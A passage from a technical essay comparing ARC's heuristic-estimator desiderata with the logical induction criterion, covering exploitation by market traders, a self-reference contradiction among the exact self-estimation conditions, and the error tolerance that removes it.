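ARC wants an estimator that runs in time polynomial in the length of its input. If a fast program also lists Πₙ, an efficient trader can run the estimator to find the day's prices before trading, then exploit the market by betting on sentences such as "my price today is below 0.50". The market can avoid this exploitation only if Πₙ grows faster than any polynomial in n. The set of all arguments of up to n characters grows this fast. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are already 100 million strings of four characters.

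Another kind of trader bets on patterns. In an endless version of the sum, 70 per cent of the terms might be 1 without anyone having supplied a reason. The estimator then prices each claim that a term is 1 at 0.50. A trader who buys one share at a time, waiting for each to settle, gains an average of 0.20 per share. The criterion allows such gains for any finite period, so the estimator can still meet it if the reason eventually appears in Πₙ and the estimator applies it to later terms. If there is no reason, the gains never end. A strictly deductive estimator can therefore meet the criterion only if every lasting pattern that a fast program could bet on has a reason that an argument can express. This condition is an unproved no-coincidence principle for infinite sequences.

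The two sets of demands conflict more directly over sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. The presumption of independence assigns probability 0 to the claim that there are only finitely many twin primes. If the axioms cannot settle this claim, a trader can exploit a market that prices it at 0 by collecting a free share every day, since each share is worth a dollar in some consistent world.

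Not every unprovable sentence has this effect. Christiano and colleagues suspected in 2022 that unprovability is common. Their example was the claim that, for a function f whose values are 0 or 1 without any structure, more than 1 per cent of the first N values are 1 for every N above 100. A proof would presumably need some structure in f. But presuming independence doesn't make the claim certain, because it fails if at most one of the first 101 values is 1. That has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁹, and other ways of failing add almost nothing. Non-dogmatism allows an estimate just short of 1. The conflict arises only when infinitely many chances bring the estimate to exactly 0 or 1.

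One could avoid the free shares by setting each price to 99 per cent of the estimate plus 1 per cent of a price from a second linear rule, one that keeps the prices of open sentences away from 0 and 1. The mixture is still linear, but it no longer presumes independence exactly. If the estimator gives two unrelated claims 0.10 each and the second rule treats them as independent fair coin flips, each claim gets a price of 0.104. Their conjunction gets a price of 0.0124, whereas the product of their prices is about 0.0108.

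The estimates may also fail to converge. Whoever chooses the order in which arguments enter Πₙ could make the estimate of the clamped sum oscillate forever, and a trader could buy when the estimate is low and sell when it is high.

### Letting the market judge the estimator

In the third design, one of the traders runs the estimator. It takes a sentence φ and arguments from some source, calculates an estimate e, and orders e − p shares at price p. Let y be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The trader's gain is (e − p)(y − p), which equals

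½[(y − p)² − (y − e)² + (e − p)²].

Over many bets, the trader's total gain is half the amount by which the market's total squared error exceeds the estimator's, plus half the total squared disagreement between them. The trader waits for each bet to settle before making the next, so it never has more than a dollar at risk at once.

Suppose the estimator's total squared error never exceeds the market's by more than some fixed amount. The trader's possible losses are then limited, so in a logical inductor its gains must be limited too. The total squared disagreement must therefore be finite, so the market's prices approach the estimates on the days when the trader bets. The market thus comes to agree with any fast estimator that meets this error bound, at least on questions whose answers arrive between bets.

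How long this takes depends on the estimator's place in the algorithm's list of traders. Suppose it correctly estimates 0.90 for sentences of which 90 per cent are true, while the market stays at 0.50. The trader gains 0.16 dollars per bet on average. If it is tenth on the list, the copy with a one-dollar budget can gain at most 6144 dollars, so the market could stay at 0.50 for about 38,000 bets. If it is first, the limit is 12 dollars, which it would reach after about 75 bets.

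Putting the estimator first also determines where the market starts. Trader k joins the firm on day k, so on day 1 the firm consists of the estimator alone. The estimator doesn't trade when p = e, so the first price equals the estimate (or 0 or 1 if the estimate lies outside [0, 1]). If a second trader of the same type joins on day 2, it has half the estimator's weight. This early influence partly makes up for an inductor's lack of experience with new kinds of argument, because the estimate affects prices before the estimator has a track record. But the designer chooses that initial weight, and it does not follow from the criterion.

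The market can also learn which sources are reliable. One trader might run the estimator on arguments from Alice and another on arguments from Bob. If Bob presents only negative terms, the trader that relies on him loses its budget and his arguments stop affecting prices, a protection that ARC's estimator lacks.

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues discussed related work by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who asked whether one algorithm's estimates could look reasonable to a large, fixed class of formal observers. Christiano's group chose the narrower goal of an estimate that looks reasonable given the arguments supplied, hoping this would allow a much broader range of arguments. An inductor's efficient traders are a fixed class, like Barak's observers, and this design also lets those traders use the supplied arguments.

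The market's prices meet the logical induction criterion because the estimator is just another efficient trader. But the prices don't inherit the estimator's properties, because traders that extrapolate from past cases also affect them, and they can depend on the order in which arguments arrive. The estimator has little influence on the prices of open sentences. If it bets against the existence of a largest pair of twin primes and the axioms never settle the question, it never places its next bet.

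### A contradiction among the exact conditions

The last two designs assumed an estimator that meets ARC's conditions exactly. Let g = G(Y | Π), and let Y be 1 if g is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Respect for proofs alone does not make this a liar paradox, despite the resemblance. If Π contained a proof that g is at least 1/2, it could also contain a proof that Y = 0. The estimator would then have to return 0, which would make the first proof's conclusion false. A proof that g is below 1/2 would fail in the same way. So no set of valid proofs can settle which side of 1/2 the estimate falls on, and the estimator does not have to determine it.

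The contradiction comes from facts that hold on both sides. Write d for |g − 1/2|, and suppose that the estimator's output for Y is a multiple of 2⁻ᵇ. Let Π contain proofs of three facts:

- **Fact A:** (Y − g)(1/2 − g) ≥ d/2. If g is below 1/2, the factors are 1/2 + d and d. Otherwise they are −(1/2 + d) and −d. The product is d/2 + d² in both cases.
- **Fact B:** Y ≤ 2ᵇ · d. If Y is 1, then g is below 1/2 by at least one step of 2⁻ᵇ.
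- **Fact C:** d ≥ 1/2 − g.

The conditions on estimators now lead to a contradiction.

1. By iterated estimation, the estimate of g is g itself, so by linearity the estimate of Y − g is 0.
2. By error orthogonality, with g as the multiplier, the estimate of (Y − g) · g is 0.
3. The product in Fact A equals ½(Y − g) − (Y − g) · g, so its estimate is 0. By Fact A, the estimate of d is at most 0.
4. By Fact B, the estimate of Y is at most 0. This estimate is g, so g ≤ 0.
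5. By Fact C, the estimate of d is at least 1/2 − g, which is at least 1/2. This contradicts step 3.

Iterated estimation alone would not cause the problem. An estimator could return 1/2 for Y while treating its own output, g, as equally likely to be 0 or 1. Its estimates of Y and g would both be 1/2, as iterated estimation requires, but its estimate of (Y − g) · g would be −1/2, which violates error orthogonality.

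Fact B is also essential. Without it, the estimator could return exactly 1/2 and correctly estimate d as 0. Y would then be 0, so the estimate of Y would be wrong by 1/2, but nothing in Π would show this.

Y mentions the estimate from Π, and Π contains proofs about Y, so one has to define them together. The recursion theorem of computability theory makes this possible because it lets a program use its own text. One program can print both Y and Π, and each can refer to that program. Π cannot contain a full copy of itself along with other text, so the argument assumes, among other things, that the conditions cover expressions that name a set of arguments by giving a program that prints it.

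One must also be able to prove that the estimator halts on this input and outputs at most b binary digits. A known limit on its running time is enough, because a program cannot write more digits than it takes steps. Π has to include the number b, but even a very large b takes few characters to write.

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues left open whether special-casing could always add the two self-estimation conditions to an estimator that is linear and respects proofs. Under these assumptions, special-casing cannot always add them, at least not exactly.

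### How much error removes it

Suppose each self-estimation condition may be off by up to ε. The same steps then show that g is at least 1/2 − 4ε and at most 3 · 2ᵇ · ε. These bounds contradict each other only if ε is below 1/(6 · 2ᵇ + 8), which is about 2⁻ᵇ/6. With δ = 2⁻ᵇ, the following estimates satisfy all three facts and linearity, with errors of exactly δ/6:

| Quantity | Estimate | Exact conditions require |
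|---|---|---|
| Y | 1/2 | |
| g | 1/2 − δ/6 | 1/2 |
| d | δ/2 | |
| (Y − g)(1/2 − g) | δ/4 | 0 |
| (Y − g) · g | −δ/6 | 0 |

Adding sharper facts to Π could rule out these particular numbers, but an example with slightly larger errors is consistent with those facts too. Suppose the estimator returns 1/2 for Y but assigns probability 1/2 to its own output being 1/2 − δ, and probability 1/4 each to its being 1/2 and 1/2 + δ. Its estimates are then averages over possible cases, so they satisfy every linear inequality that holds in all of those cases. The errors in the two conditions are about δ/4.

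For an output with 64 binary digits after the point, δ/6 is about 10⁻²⁰, so the exact conditions fail by an amount that would hardly matter in practice. But any allowance for this error has to be proportional to the size of the quantities. If linearity is exact, multiplying Y by a million also multiplies the error by a million, so a fixed allowance for every expression would be equivalent to no allowance. Relaxing the conditions in this way removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that any estimator meets them.

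### How an inductor handles the same sentence

Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to p, and call this paradox resistance. If the price were at least 0.05 below p on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on those days and a trader could keep profiting by buying it. If the price were at least 0.05 above p on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days and a trader could keep profiting by selling it. The same reasoning applies to any smaller margin.

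With p = 1/2, the market's position resembles the estimator's. Its expected value for the gap between its price and 1/2 becomes almost 0, which is correct. The two differ on Fact B. A market that always rounded its prices to whole cents would eventually price χₙ at exactly 0.50 every day. Every χₙ would then be false, and a trader could sell one share at a time and keep the 50 cents. So a logical inductor has to use more and more digits in its prices.

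The coefficient 2ᵇ in Fact B grows with the number of digits b. The theorem that guarantees a market's prices satisfy linear inequalities covers only coefficients within a fixed bound, so it doesn't guarantee that they satisfy Fact B. The inductor's theorems about its own prices also allow errors that shrink over time, and the error needed to avoid the contradiction, about 2⁻ᵇ/6, shrinks too.

The multiplier in the contradiction, 1/2 − g, is continuous, so an inductor could use it as a weight after rescaling. The inductor avoids the contradiction here because it only has to meet the condition approximately. The continuity requirement matters only for excluding weights that jump at 1/2. As with self-trust, such a jump would leave a discrepancy of about 1/4 no matter how late the day, which would be too large for an allowed error that shrinks to zero.

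Christiano and colleagues suggested a different response to paradox in 2022, before they proposed the self-estimation conditions. They considered a sentence that is true exactly when no set of arguments can guarantee it a positive estimate. They expected the sentence to be true and its estimate to oscillate forever. Whenever one argument raised the estimate, another could use the fact that the estimate was now high as evidence against the sentence. They saw such oscillation as compatible with their goals, and it violates none of the conditions on estimators, but in a market a trader could exploit it.

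### Conflicts and differences of scope

The table compares the three designs. "Slow" refers to the version of the algorithm that is exactly coherent every day. The last column describes the market's prices, not the trader's estimates.

| Condition | Inductor reading proofs | Estimator posting prices | Estimator as a trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants and linearity | Exact for truth values, but slow | Exact | Exact for truth values, but slow |
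| Respect for proofs | Exact for published theorems, but slow | Exact for proofs in Πₙ | Exact for published theorems, but slow |
| Irrelevant arguments | May change a price | No effect | May change a price |
| Repetition and order | No effect within a condition | No effect | Order may matter |
| Presumption of independence | Only where frequencies support it | Yes | As a starting point |
| Iterated estimation and error orthogonality | Approximate, over time | Contradictory if exact | Approximate, over time |
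| X-accuracy | On average over days | Not known | On average over days |
| Matching random sampling without extrapolating | No | Not known | No |
| Logical induction criterion | Yes, if one market serves all sets | No, because of open sentences | Yes |

Many of the differences are in scope. For example, the desiderata for heuristic estimators compare sets of arguments, while the logical induction criterion follows one market over time. The limits on computing time also differ, because an estimator's depends on the length of the arguments and a trader's depends on the number of the day. A system could report both the estimate that a given set of arguments supports and the market's current price. For the twin prime conjecture these might be 1 and 0.97, and this difference would violate neither proposal.

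The two sets of demands conflict when one number has to meet both. The number cannot be 0 for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove and also stop a trader from exploiting it by collecting free shares. If it depends only on the set of arguments and takes every computed term at face value, someone can make it swing forever by choosing which terms to supply next.

The conflict over extrapolation is harder to remove by adjusting a formula. An inductor has to respond to any lasting pattern that a fast trader can find, while ARC wants an estimator to wait until it has a reason for the pattern. The same number could meet both demands only if every such pattern has a reason and the estimator eventually receives it.
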